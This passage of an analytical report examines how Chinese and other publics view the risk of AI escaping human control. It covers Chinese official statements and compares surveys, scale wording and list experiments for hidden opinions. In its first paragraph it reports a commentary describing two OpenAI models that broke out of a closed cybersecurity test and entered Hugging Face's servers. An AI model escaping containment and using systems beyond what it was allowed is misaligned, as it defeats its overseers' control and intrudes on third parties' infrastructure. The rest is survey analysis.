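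A week after the speech, the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published a commentary about two OpenAI models that had broken out of a closed cybersecurity test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary, Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control. It also quoted a sceptic, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, but concluded that more and more people see the risk as real. It mainly blamed the United States, for leaving AI to the market.

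The strongest warning came in the journal itself on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay later repeats, word for word in Chinese, the 2021 norms' instruction to keep AI always under human control.

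Readers of shortened versions could get quite different impressions. The English summary of Xi's speech in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) keeps the line about AI always being under human control but omits the one about preventing the loss of that control. On 27 November the journal's website republished only the part of Qing Yuan's essay about challenges, as Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). This excerpt contains the warning about human survival but not the instruction to keep control.

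These texts weaken the idea that the state hides the risk of losing control, but they don't refute Wang's argument that the state sets the terms of discussion. The statements by Xi, Zhong Yan and Qing Yuan contain no criticism of a Chinese AI company or regulator. A Chinese citizen can evidently repeat that advanced AI might escape control, but Lao's treatment suggests that the same citizen could not safely publish an article arguing that the Chinese government is failing to prevent this.

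### What the two messages predict

Chinese officials say that AI could escape human control and that it must stay under control. The second statement is mostly an instruction, not a guarantee. But Xi also said that China is continuously improving its laws and policies to make sure that AI is controllable, and a listener who trusts the government could easily take this as a promise that the state will prevent a loss of control.

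The messages should have different effects on survey answers, depending on which of them people believe.

| Survey question | Believes only the warning | Believes only the promise | Believes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI escape human control? | Yes | No | Yes, without state action |
| Will humans always keep control? | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, because the state will act |
| Does losing control worry you? | Often | Seldom | Somewhat |
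| Is strict regulation needed? | Yes | Yes, and it is in place | Yes, and it will work |

Someone who believes both messages may become more aware of the danger and more confident at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person first thinks AI would have a 20% chance of escaping control if governments did nothing, and that governments have a 50% chance of preventing it. The person's estimate of the chance of losing control is then 10%. After a year of official statements, the person raises the first figure to 60% and the second to 90%. The estimated chance of losing control falls to 6%, even though the danger without government action now looks three times as great.

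Chinese respondents can now agree that AI might escape human control without contradicting the leadership, because Xi and Qiushi have said as much. Fear of contradicting the government is therefore a poor explanation for why a respondent would deny the danger after July 2026. It could still explain why some agree that "AI will always remain controllable", since that statement closely resembles an official slogan. Some respondents may agree with the statement to endorse the policy, without making a forecast.

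*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on household interviews with 10,294 adults in China, conducted between October 2024 and February 2025. It found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents in the main analysis rated AI's benefits at 4.97 on average and its risks at 4.50, both above the midpoint. The paper suggests that where a trusted government leads regulation, people may feel protected and so accept a technology they consider risky.

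One would expect this from people who believe both messages, but the study doesn't establish that trust in the government is the reason. It measured trust in automated technology and asked about risks in areas such as jobs, privacy and bias. It does count against the view that Chinese people are too frightened to admit any worry, because respondents admitted worries in face-to-face interviews for a survey led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. Official surveys can also record pessimism on related subjects. Lawfare noted that sentiment about employment fell to a record low in a 2025 survey by China's central bank.

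### Evidence that news affects attitudes

If state influence on the news makes people confident, those who follow AI more often in the Chinese media should be more positive about it. Cui and Wu (2019), whose study Brauner and colleagues summarize, tested this with an online survey of 738 people in mainland China in November 2017. They asked how often people followed AI on television, in newspapers, on WeChat and on the microblogging site Weibo. They compared the answers with people's views of AI's benefits and risks, controlling for demographics, emotions, respect for scientists and how much people thought AI would affect their own lives.

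People who followed AI on television or WeChat saw more benefits in it, but none of the four kinds of media use was significantly related to perceived risk. Cui and Wu argue that the coverage leads people to notice benefits because the government supports AI and has great influence over the media's agenda.

The relationship was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in television use went with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in perceived benefits, or about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Together, the four kinds of media use accounted for 3.7% of the variation in perceived benefits. The causation may also run the other way, because people who like AI may seek out programmes about it. Newspaper readers saw fewer benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of state influence, because the Chinese state controls newspapers too. Cui and Wu suggest that newspapers'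 longer, more carefully checked articles encourage critical thought.

The finding about risk is weak evidence about belief in lasting control. Cui and Wu measured risk with four statements. Two were that AI would threaten human society and challenge its continuity, but an optimist could agree with the other two, that it would affect future generations and change living standards. A combined score could therefore miss an effect of the news on fear of losing control. The survey also took place five years before ChatGPT and long before Xi's warning.

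Comparisons with Germany fit the same pattern. Brauner and colleagues cite Qiu (2024), who found that Chinese outlets presented AI as innovative and promising, while German outlets were more cautious about privacy, fakes and effects on daily life. They also cite Sindermann and colleagues (2022), who found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not differ from them in fear of it. If positive coverage reduced fear, the Chinese participants should have been less afraid. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and none of these studies measured what each participant had read.

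Following the news can be linked to attitudes towards AI even without state control of the media. Wen and Chen surveyed 502 people in Taiwan, where the press is free, and found that following science news and knowing about AI mattered more than political ideology for opinions of present-day, specialized AI. People who respected scientific authority tended to have more favourable views, as in Cui and Wu's survey on the mainland. A link between media use and optimism in China is therefore not enough to show that propaganda causes the optimism.

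Experiments can avoid the problem of people choosing their own news, but the available one is small and did not address whether people expect humans to keep control of AI. *Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how online opinion leaders affected 102 participants in a study of Chinese university students. When the tone was negative, participants who saw opinion leaders with more credible expertise rated AI as more useful and easier to use. This suggests that negative posts about AI don't necessarily put people off it.

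### Telling influence from experience

Chinese people may like AI because it has helped them, rather than because of state influence. Asterisk cites the Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which 88% of Chinese respondents intentionally used AI, compared with 48% of Americans. Confidence is also high in India, Brazil and Nigeria, whose governments have much less control over public debate than China's. Optimism about AI therefore doesn't require state control, although state control may still add to it in China.

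Some people in China have had bad experiences with AI, however. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) tells the story of Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing. Two weeks after his boss asked him that question, he and 160 colleagues lost their jobs. If opinions depend mainly on personal experience, people like Fei should be markedly less positive about AI than colleagues who kept their jobs and work faster with it. If official messages matter more, the two groups should differ less, and opinions should change when the messages do.

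The state can also influence people's experience of AI, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. The Next Web reported that the government has been warning employers, especially technology companies, not to cut jobs openly. If companies comply, fewer workers will connect a colleague's departure with AI. Their good impression of the technology would then come from their own experience, but the government would have helped shape that experience.

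The change in official language in 2026 makes it possible to test this view. The Ipsos, Edelman and Melbourne surveys in which China appeared so confident all took place before Xi spoke publicly about AI and loss of control. Pollsters could repeat the questions and see whether people who heard the speech became more worried, more confident in the government, or both. They could also ask separately about Chinese and American systems. Commentaries like Zhong Yan's should mainly raise fears about American systems, whereas good experiences with a chatbot give people little reason to distinguish between the two.

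An experiment would be more conclusive. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the official warning, the promise of control, both or neither, then ask how likely humans are to keep control of AI. They could give other groups several months of free access to a useful AI tool and ask the same question. To detect preference falsification, they could use a list experiment. Respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so no individual's answer to any one statement is revealed. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it.

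Cui and Wu's data contain a hint about how such tests might turn out. Heavier television viewers saw more benefit in AI only among people who felt that AI had little to do with their own lives. In that group, the average rating of AI's benefits was 3.63 among light viewers and 3.93 among heavy viewers, while among people who felt strongly affected by AI it barely differed. Media may therefore influence people most when they have the least experience of their own. Most Chinese people now have some experience of whether AI is useful, but nobody has lived with AI that humans might be unable to stop. People depend on what others tell them about that, so official messages could influence belief in lasting control more than they influence the optimism that most surveys measure.

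## The view that publics differ less than the headlines suggest

Some recent surveys suggest that the gap between nations is smaller than the headlines imply. Explanations based on economic growth or state influence assume that the gap is large. Every country has both confident and worried people, and when pollsters ask about a specific use of AI, the mix is often fairly similar across countries. The evidence supports this view well for Europe, Taiwan and the United States, but less well for mainland China, especially on whether AI will stay under human control.

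The largest survey supporting this view comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a group of research institutes that put the same questions to people in their own countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. Roughly six in ten worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% felt uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car, and about half felt uncomfortable about having a robot operate on them. Only about 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people living in the same country.

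### Variation between and within countries

A Finn and an American may give different answers because typical opinion differs between their countries, or simply because they disagree, as two Finns might. To separate these, statisticians start with the variance, which is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean. For countries with equal numbers of respondents, it is the sum of two parts:

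- *B*, the between-country part, is the average squared distance of the countries' means from the overall mean.
- *W*, the within-country part, is the average squared distance of people's answers from their own country's mean.

The share due to country is *B*/(*B* + *W*). It would be 100% if people within each country all gave the same answer but countries differed, and 0% if every country had the same mean. A share of 6% means knowing where someone lives barely helps in guessing their answer.

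Some of the variation within countries is noise, because people misread questions or would answer differently on another day. This noise makes country look less important than it is. If half of the within-country variation in the ISSP data were noise, country would still account for only about 11% of the real differences in opinion, rather than 6%.

Age, sex and education may shape attitudes to AI more than nationality does. In a 20-country survey summarized by Brauner and colleagues, S. Wang (2025) found that these three traits were the main influences, and that men, younger people and the more educated tended to be more positive.

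The ISSP countries also don't divide neatly into confident and anxious groups. Filipinos expressed the most concern on all three questions, although South-East Asians are among the most optimistic in Ipsos polls. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars but were close to the average on surgery.

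None of the three questions is about keeping control of AI. In ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023), the first measures how worried people are that machines, software and AI will "take over many of the jobs done by humans" within ten years. For the other two, respondents rate their comfort with surgery and driverless cars from 0 to 10. A passenger in a driverless car gives up control, but only of that car for one journey.

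Mainland China did not take part in the ISSP survey. ISSP's *News Archive* lists 27 countries in the first release of the data, and the second release added only Spain and Taiwan. The survey therefore can't show that China resembles the other countries, even if many of them resemble one another. The participating institutes also collected their answers at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, while AI was changing quickly, so some apparent differences between countries may be differences between years.

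### One question about control in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, mainly about military uses of AI. Differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in support for these uses. Adjusting for people's age, sex, education and other opinions, such as how much AI benefits society, reduced the between-country variance by almost half. National averages therefore differed partly because some countries have more people who think well of AI or favour military force.

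The survey also measured agreement with four statements about the risks of AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was about control: "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives." The others were that AI "is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment", that it "will allow parties to manipulate voters more successfully", and that unchecked AI development "could pose existential threats to humanity". The table gives the average for each statement and the average for four statements about AI's benefits.

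| Country | Losing control over our lives | Job losses | Manipulated voters | Threat to humanity | All four risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.20 | 4.67 | 4.55 | 4.89 | 4.56 | 5.24 |
| Finland | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.08 | 5.54 | 5.07 | 4.11 |
| Germany | 5.05 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.03 | 4.91 | 4.25 |
| Taiwan | 5.11 | 5.29 | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.12 | 5.00 |
| Italy | 5.12 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.85 | 4.99 | 4.45 |
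| Spain | 5.19 | 5.34 | 5.24 | 5.40 | 5.28 | 4.69 |
| United States | 5.27 | 5.23 | 5.16 | 5.59 | 5.30 | 4.55 |
| France | 5.31 | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.65 | 5.43 | 4.25 |
| Britain | 5.34 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.60 | 5.39 | 4.37 |

The control statement is the closest available like-for-like comparison of China, the United States and Europe. China's average was 1.07 points below the American average and 0.54 below that of Finland, the next lowest. The other eight countries were all within 0.6 points of each other. If the samples were random, the margin of error on each average would be about 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain China's position. China and the United States also differed more on control than on any of the other three risks.

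Chinese respondents averaged 4.20 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so even they leaned very slightly towards agreeing that we risk losing control. Their answers also varied more than those in any other country, with a standard deviation of 1.72, compared with 1.62 in the United States and 1.30 in Taiwan. A general habit of choosing high or low numbers doesn't explain the results, because China had the highest average for benefits and the lowest for risks.

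The statement is about people's control over their own lives, which they could lose even if humans could still switch off every AI system. It also mentions only a risk, so someone who expects humans to stay in control could agree with it. The statement about threats to humanity is also a poor measure of belief in lasting control. It concerns "unchecked" development, which someone could consider dangerous even if they were certain that humans will keep AI in check.

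Translation may account for some of the differences. Ipsos, which ran the survey, translated the questionnaire from German into English and then from English into the other languages. In the German version, AI *will* destroy many jobs and uncontrolled development *will* be an existential threat, whereas the English version uses "is likely to" and "could". People are usually less likely to agree with firmer predictions, which may be one reason Germans seemed the least worried about jobs.

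The control statement was also worded differently in the two Chinese-speaking samples. Respondents in mainland China rated the statement that we "may" lose control over our lives, while those in Taiwan rated the statement that we "may face the risk" of losing it, which is easier to accept. The softer wording could explain some of the 0.91-point gap between the samples. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether answers to the military AI questions were comparable across countries, but they report no such test for the risk statements.

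People in Taiwan rated AI's benefits almost as highly as people in mainland China did, but their average on losing control was about the same as Italy's. Sharing a written language and much of a culture evidently doesn't guarantee similar views about control. Stronger state influence over debate on the mainland could explain the difference, which would fit Wang's argument, but so could differences in wording, the economy or people's experience of AI. The survey ended on 2 March 2026, more than four months before Xi's speech about preventing loss of control, so it doesn't measure how people responded to the speech.

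The sample is also limited because Ipsos drew respondents from its online panel, with quotas for age, sex and region, and aimed to represent only adults who use the internet.

Respondents in the nine countries differed less over what AI should be allowed to do than over what it might do. Chinese respondents were less worried than others about losing control over their lives, but on average, respondents in every country agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was 5.49 in China and between 5.71 and 6.17 elsewhere. In every country, the least popular of six military uses was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

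### Hope and fear in China and Germany

A 2022 comparison of China and Germany by Sindermann and colleagues, which Brauner and colleagues cite, suggested that two countries can differ greatly in their hopes for AI while having similar fears. It found a clear difference in acceptance of AI but not in fear.

This does not establish that the two publics are equally afraid. The 879 Chinese participants were mostly students and averaged 21 years old, while the 367 Germans were volunteers who averaged 35. In the Chinese sample, answers to the three questions about fear were only weakly correlated, which makes a real difference between the two groups harder to detect. An earlier study by the same research group, with different participants, found more fear among Germans.

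The larger survey by Jungherr and colleagues shows a similar pattern. China's average for benefits was 0.99 points above Germany's, but its average for risks was only 0.35 points lower. The gap varied across the four risks in that average. Chinese respondents were slightly more worried than Germans about job losses and almost as worried about a threat to humanity, but 0.85 points less worried about losing control over their lives. A general measure of fear could therefore show little difference between two publics that differ in how much they worry about losing control.

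The United States fits this pattern less well. The Chinese average was 0.69 points higher than the American average for benefits and 0.74 points lower for risks, so the two publics differed about as much on risks as on benefits.

The much smaller study by Brauner and colleagues points the same way on control. Its Chinese participants thought losing control less likely than its German participants did, and they also seemed less troubled by the prospect. On a scale from −100 to +100, Chinese participants rated the personal risk to them if it happened at 6.7, compared with 70.4 for Germans.

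Across all 71 statements, the Chinese and German groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were, but the Chinese group welcomed them more, with an average rating of 19.7 compared with −11.9. Even so, statements that one group rated more favourably tended to get better ratings from the other too, with a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Results for individual statements need great caution because so few people rated each one, and the researchers also advise caution about them. Every German participant who rated the statement that AI "knows my secrets" gave it the lowest possible score for value, and every Chinese participant who rated criminal misuse of AI gave it the highest possible score for risk. Such agreement would be very unlikely among a thousand people. The result on control is more believable because it agrees with the nine-country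 survey, but it adds little evidence of its own.

### Small shares and large majorities

Percentages can differ greatly between countries even when country accounts for little of the variation. In the ISSP data, country accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation, yet about 43% of Finns and 82% of Filipinos worried about AI taking jobs. A newspaper could accurately report that most Filipinos worry about this and most Finns don't.

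A country share of 6% is compatible with large differences between countries' percentages. Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of worried people to everyone else. The standard formula for such models sets *W* at π²/3, or about 3.29. A 6% share then implies that *B* is about 0.21, so the standard deviation of countries' log-odds is about 0.46. If 60% of people worry in a typical country, its log-odds are 0.41. Two standard deviations below and above this correspond to 38% and 79%, close to the range that ISSP found.

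Answers about losing control show a similar effect. Many are near the middle of the scale, so a modest shift in the average moves many people from one side to the other. If answers in each country followed a bell curve with the reported average and standard deviation, about 68% of Americans and 43% of Chinese respondents would choose 5 or higher, agreeing that we risk losing control over our lives.

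But the two publics would still overlap a lot. In a comparison of just these two countries, nationality would account for about 9% of the variation in answers. A randomly chosen Chinese respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen American about one time in three. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what one person thinks, but a gap of 25 percentage points could matter a great deal in a referendum.

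How much country seems to matter also depends on which countries are surveyed. The published averages and standard deviations imply that country accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers to the control statement across the nine countries. Without China, the figure falls to a little over 1%. In Edelman's five-country poll, which included China, country would account for about 18% of the variation in whether people trusted AI. ISSP's 5 to 7% might have been higher if China had taken part.

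## What Chinese respondents say when asked about losing control

In 2021, 68% of respondents to an online questionnaire in China thought that very advanced AI posed a risk to human existence. In 2024, only 17% of students at the country's two leading universities thought that AI could threaten the human race. This gap is larger than the one between Chinese and American answers in the nine-country survey, but much of it probably comes from differences in the questions and how they were asked. Neither survey included a question about whether humans will always keep control.

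### Strong AI in 2021

Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid answers for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. They defined strong AI as AI that equals or surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. Of their respondents, 68.41% thought it would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77.13% thought people should develop it.

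These shares add up to well over 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 45% wanted humanity to build something they considered a risk to human existence. About 69% also thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. Many respondents evidently thought people could avoid the danger, so the 68% doesn't measure how many expected a catastrophe.

When Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the risks of strong AI in their own words, the most common worry was that it would be uncontrollable and might therefore challenge or even destroy humanity. Some people wrote about machines ruling or enslaving humans, and others about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. The survey also included 63 holders of academic honours, of whom 72.13% saw an existential risk. Their reasons included humans' inability to constrain how such systems behave.

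These written answers are good evidence that loss of control was a familiar idea to this group in 2021, because respondents had no list of risks to choose from. They don't show how common the worry was, since Zeng and Sun give no count. The question also implied that there were risks to describe, and other questions in the survey may already have prompted respondents to think about existential risk.

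The respondents were not typical of the Chinese public. About 29% worked in AI research or development and 27% in other natural sciences. The researchers posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it with friends and groups on WeChat. Zeng, who warned the United Nations Security Council about human extinction two years later, probably had contacts who had thought about the subject more than most people.

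### Students in 2024

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited the students through Treehole, online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80).

Only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI could pose a threat to the human race, while 63.71% disagreed and the rest were neutral or uncertain. What they were agreeing with is not entirely clear, because the article says the question asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but describes the answers as agreement that such a threat was possible. A student might accept the possibility without being worried.

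Other answers in the same survey suggest more concern. When students ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. But when they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The survey could therefore be cited to show either that existential risk is one of Chinese students' main worries about AI or that they dismiss it.

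The students were also less confident about AI's development than you would guess from the 17%. Although 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, 60.7% disagreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. At least 24% must have disagreed both with that statement and with the statement that AI threatened humanity, so many students were probably thinking of smaller dangers when they considered safety. Most students (85.3%) wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

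The students were less relaxed about AI in daily life than American adults were. Corvino and Li asked them a question copied from an American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. About 49% of the students worried little or not at all about the effects of AI on their lives, compared with 72% of the American adults.

### How one country yields both 68% and 17%

Zeng and Sun asked respondents to imagine AI at least as intelligent as humans in every way. Corvino and Li asked about AI more generally, and only half of their students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. Someone who doubts this has less reason to fear that AI could threaten the human race, but could still agree that strong AI would be dangerous if it existed.

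The answer options also matter. Zeng and Sun appear to have asked a yes-or-no question about whether strong AI poses a risk, and someone who sees even a small chance of disaster can reasonably answer yes. The students could choose a neutral answer, and 18.97% were neutral or uncertain.

| Treatment of the students' answers | Share seeing a threat |
|---|---|
| As published | 17% |
| Half of the neutral students count as seeing a threat | 27% |
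| Only students who expect AI to surpass humans count | Up to 35% |
| Both changes | Up to 54% |

The last two rows assume that everyone who saw a threat also expected AI to become more intelligent than humans. Some students probably feared less intelligent systems, perhaps ones used by an army, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, the definition and the answer format could plausibly explain more than half of the 51-point gap.

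Differences between the samples could explain some of the remaining difference. People who volunteer for a questionnaire about strong AI tend to take the idea seriously, whereas Corvino and Li paid participants and so probably attracted more students with no particular interest in the subject. The large number of AI specialists in Zeng and Sun's sample is not the explanation, because they were somewhat less likely than others to see an existential risk and so lowered the total.

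The dates are a weaker explanation, because worry about AI in China seems to have grown between the two surveys. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compared Chinese Academy of Social Sciences surveys of 4,000 urban internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and optimism about AI fell. If the students followed this trend, a survey in 2021 would have found even fewer of them worried. But fraud was among the harms most prominent in the news in 2023, and people can become more worried about fraud while finding the idea of human extinction less convincing.

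Zeng and Sun's figure is therefore better evidence of what people already interested in AI thought about hypothetical human-level systems, and Corvino and Li's of how worried elite students were about AI as they knew it in 2024. The students will probably have more influence on Chinese policy in the coming decades, but Zeng and Sun's respondents answered a question closer to the usual loss-of-control scenario, in which AI is too capable for people to stop.

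### Pausing large models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) describes an anonymous online survey of 566 people in China, conducted within a week of the letter. Zeng founded the centre and worked on the survey.

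Respondents split into three groups of similar size over whether to pause AI development. One group supported a pause, either on systems more powerful than GPT-4 (27.39%) or on all research into large models (5.65%). A second group opposed a pause (30.57%), and a third thought it would not work (29.51%).

Supporters' reasons included lack of control, misuse, unemployment, the difficulty of explaining what large models do, and the harm or enslavement of humanity. Some wrote that no effective method of regulation existed yet. Some opponents thought that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that nobody could really stop development. Others considered large models overrated and thought that AI would never have abilities beyond human imagination, which made the concerns "meaningless".

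People may oppose a pause because they believe AI will always obey people, or because they fear losing control but expect a pause to change nothing. Opposition is therefore a poor measure of confidence in human control. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence offered the second group a separate answer, which makes its results easier to interpret than those of a question offering only support or opposition.

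Corvino and Li did not offer that option when they asked their students about a six-month pause a year later. They found 35.16% in favour, 43.29% against, and 21% neutral or uncertain. Support was almost the same as in the 2023 survey, where 33.04% favoured one of two kinds of pause. Opposition was much higher than in 2023, perhaps because some students who thought a pause would fail answered that they were against it.

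In the 2023 survey, many respondents were optimistic about large models but also wanted restraint. About 86% expected continued work on the models to benefit society, so at least 19% must have both expected benefits and supported some kind of pause. Even more, 90.81%, wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in public-facing services, as did 81.43% of those who worked on large models. The survey's respondents were unusually familiar with the technology, however, since 92% had heard of giant AI models before taking it.

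### The general public

The best recent evidence about the wider public comes from China's national survey of scientific literacy. In *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("Chinese citizens' understanding of AI and attitudes towards it"), Tang Delong and colleagues (2025) analysed 15,149 answers to the survey's 2024 questions about AI, weighted to match the population aged 18 to 69. Two-thirds of respondents answered online after receiving a text message, and the rest were interviewed at home.

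Nearly half of the respondents (48.4%) felt as much worry as hope about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 31.6% felt more hope than worry. They were more cautious than the Chinese respondents in Ipsos's polls, about four in five of whom saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Some of the difference is probably because people with mixed feelings could choose a middle option in this survey but had to pick a side in Ipsos's.

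In the survey, 22.0% of rural residents knew nothing at all about AI, compared with 8.3% of urban residents. Yet 50.8% of rural residents were very confident in China's progress in AI, compared with 44.0% of urban residents. Online panels with too few rural respondents might therefore understate some kinds of confidence. Tang and colleagues suggest that rural people rely more on national policy and institutions when they face technological change. If so, many may also assume that the state will keep AI under control, but none of the survey's ten questions covers this.

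Yang and Zhang report no question about control either. No published survey of the general Chinese public from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a direct question about whether AI will *shikong* (失控, "get out of control") or remain *kekong* (可控, "controllable"). Jungherr and colleagues came closest in early 2026 with the statement that we may lose control over our lives as AI takes over decisions.

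The labels on the seven-point scale for this statement are another reason to be cautious about China's low score. In Taiwan the scale ran from "strongly disagree" (非常不同意) to "strongly agree" (非常同意). On the mainland it ran from 强烈反对, which usually means "strongly oppose", to 强烈赞同, "strongly endorse". Most people would understand from the context that they were rating whether the statement is true. But some may have rated whether they would welcome what it describes, and anyone afraid of losing control over their life would then choose a low number.

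Such a misunderstanding would lower China's scores for risks and raise its scores for benefits, the pattern Jungherr and colleagues found. It would also make the answers about risks vary more, because people who read the scale differently would give opposite answers about risks but usually high scores for benefits. In China the standard deviations were 1.65 to 1.72 for the four risk statements and 1.26 to 1.39 for the four benefit statements. In Taiwan, answers about risks and benefits varied about equally.

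This is suggestive but far from proof, since Chinese people may agree more about AI's benefits than about its risks. The misunderstanding also can't have been universal, because average scores for all four risks were above the midpoint. Even so, if one respondent in five answered 2 instead of 5 for this reason, China's average would fall by 0.6 points, more than half of its gap with the United States.

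### Whether people hide their fears

Preference falsification, in which respondents deliberately misstate their views, is harder to detect than misreading a scale because it can look exactly like sincere confidence. In *Lying or Believing?*, Jiang and Yang (2015) studied it using a nationwide survey that coincided with a major political purge in Shanghai in 2006. They used answers to several questions to measure expressed and actual support separately. Expressed support rose sharply after the purge.

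A list experiment can measure falsification on a particular question. One random group sees three harmless statements and agrees with *M*₁ of them on average. A second group sees the same three plus the sensitive one, and agrees with *M*₂ on average. The estimated share who agree with the sensitive statement is *M*₂ − *M*₁.

For example, suppose the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1. The difference of 0.6 means about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. If 75% agree when asked directly, then about 15% of people seem to be hiding their disagreement.

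The method hides people's opinions only when their counts are ambiguous. Anyone who agrees with all four statements reveals their opinion on the sensitive one, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them. Respondents who suspect that the authorities are monitoring the survey may still answer cautiously, in which case the experiment underestimates falsification.

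Indirect questioning is also much less precise, so small amounts of falsification are hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the 95% margin of error is nearly 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a direct question to all 2,000.

Researchers have used list experiments several times to study political opinion in China. The table gives results from online surveys in 2018 and June 2020.

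| Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts local government (2018) | 72% | 67% | 5 points |
| Trusts central government (2018) | 90% | 77% | 14 points |
| Supports removing the presidential term limit (2018) | 60% | 37% | 23 points |
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership (2020) | 94% | 65 to 70% | 24 to 29 points |
| Thinks China's system of government is best (2020) | 86% | Just over 50% | About 35 points |

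Measured falsification was smallest for trust in local government and greatest for the system of government. It was somewhat smaller for Xi than for the system, perhaps because some people were too cautious to reveal doubts about him even in a list experiment. The size of the problem is uncertain, since a face-to-face national survey in 2012 and 2013 found that people overstated their trust in the central government by only 4 points. Fear may not be the only cause. In the 2018 survey, people who adjust their behaviour more to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more, which suggests that some were following a social norm.

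No published list experiment in China appears to have asked about control of AI, so there is only indirect evidence on whether the topic is sensitive enough for false answers to distort surveys. Several results suggest that people speak fairly freely about it. The students' most common first choice among the risks of AI was surveillance and loss of privacy, a politically awkward answer in a country where the state runs extensive surveillance systems. In the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' surveys, agreement that China's AI ranks among the best in the world fell from about 70 points in 2019 to 60 in 2023, a drop that would be unlikely if respondents were trying to please a state institution.

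Chinese respondents were also willing to answer the question about losing control over their lives. Of the 1,000 people Jungherr and colleagues surveyed in China, 938 answered it, compared with 907 in the United States. Those who answered may not have been honest, but people who find a question dangerous often prefer to skip it.

Other questions about AI are more political. Corvino and Li acknowledge that respondents may fear the security services, and that their questions about regulation and cooperation with the United States had political implications. Students who opposed regulation by the Chinese government would have been rejecting an official policy. The 83.2% who said in interviews and online questionnaires that they were confident in China's AI development may likewise include people expressing loyalty. But false answers would have to be very common to overturn the result on regulation.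 Even if 30% of the students had falsely claimed to support regulation, 55% would still have supported it sincerely.

Asking Chinese respondents whether AI will always remain controllable would probably be more sensitive than asking whether AI is dangerous, because the first question echoes an official slogan. Wording that names no country or institution would reduce this problem but could not remove it.

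Falsification could also account for some of the difference between the 68% and the 17%. Zeng and Sun's survey was completely anonymous. Corvino and Li didn't attach names to answers, but they collected WeChat IDs to pay participants, and WeChat accounts are usually linked to phone numbers registered under real names. If the share of students who hid their fear of AI matched the share of people who overstated their trust in local government in 2018, the true share who saw a threat to humanity would be about 22%. Using the share for trust in the central government, it would be 31%, and even using the highest share in the table, it would be about 52%.

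The same reasoning applies to the statement that we risk losing control over our lives, where Chinese agreement is an estimated 25 points lower than American agreement. To account for the whole gap, about a quarter of Chinese respondents must have hidden their agreement, which is close to the rate of falsification on support for Xi's leadership. A question about AI and everyday decisions is unlikely to be as sensitive. If respondents hid their agreement at the rate found for trust in local government, the true gap would be about 20 points.

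## What Americans, Europeans and others say about losing control

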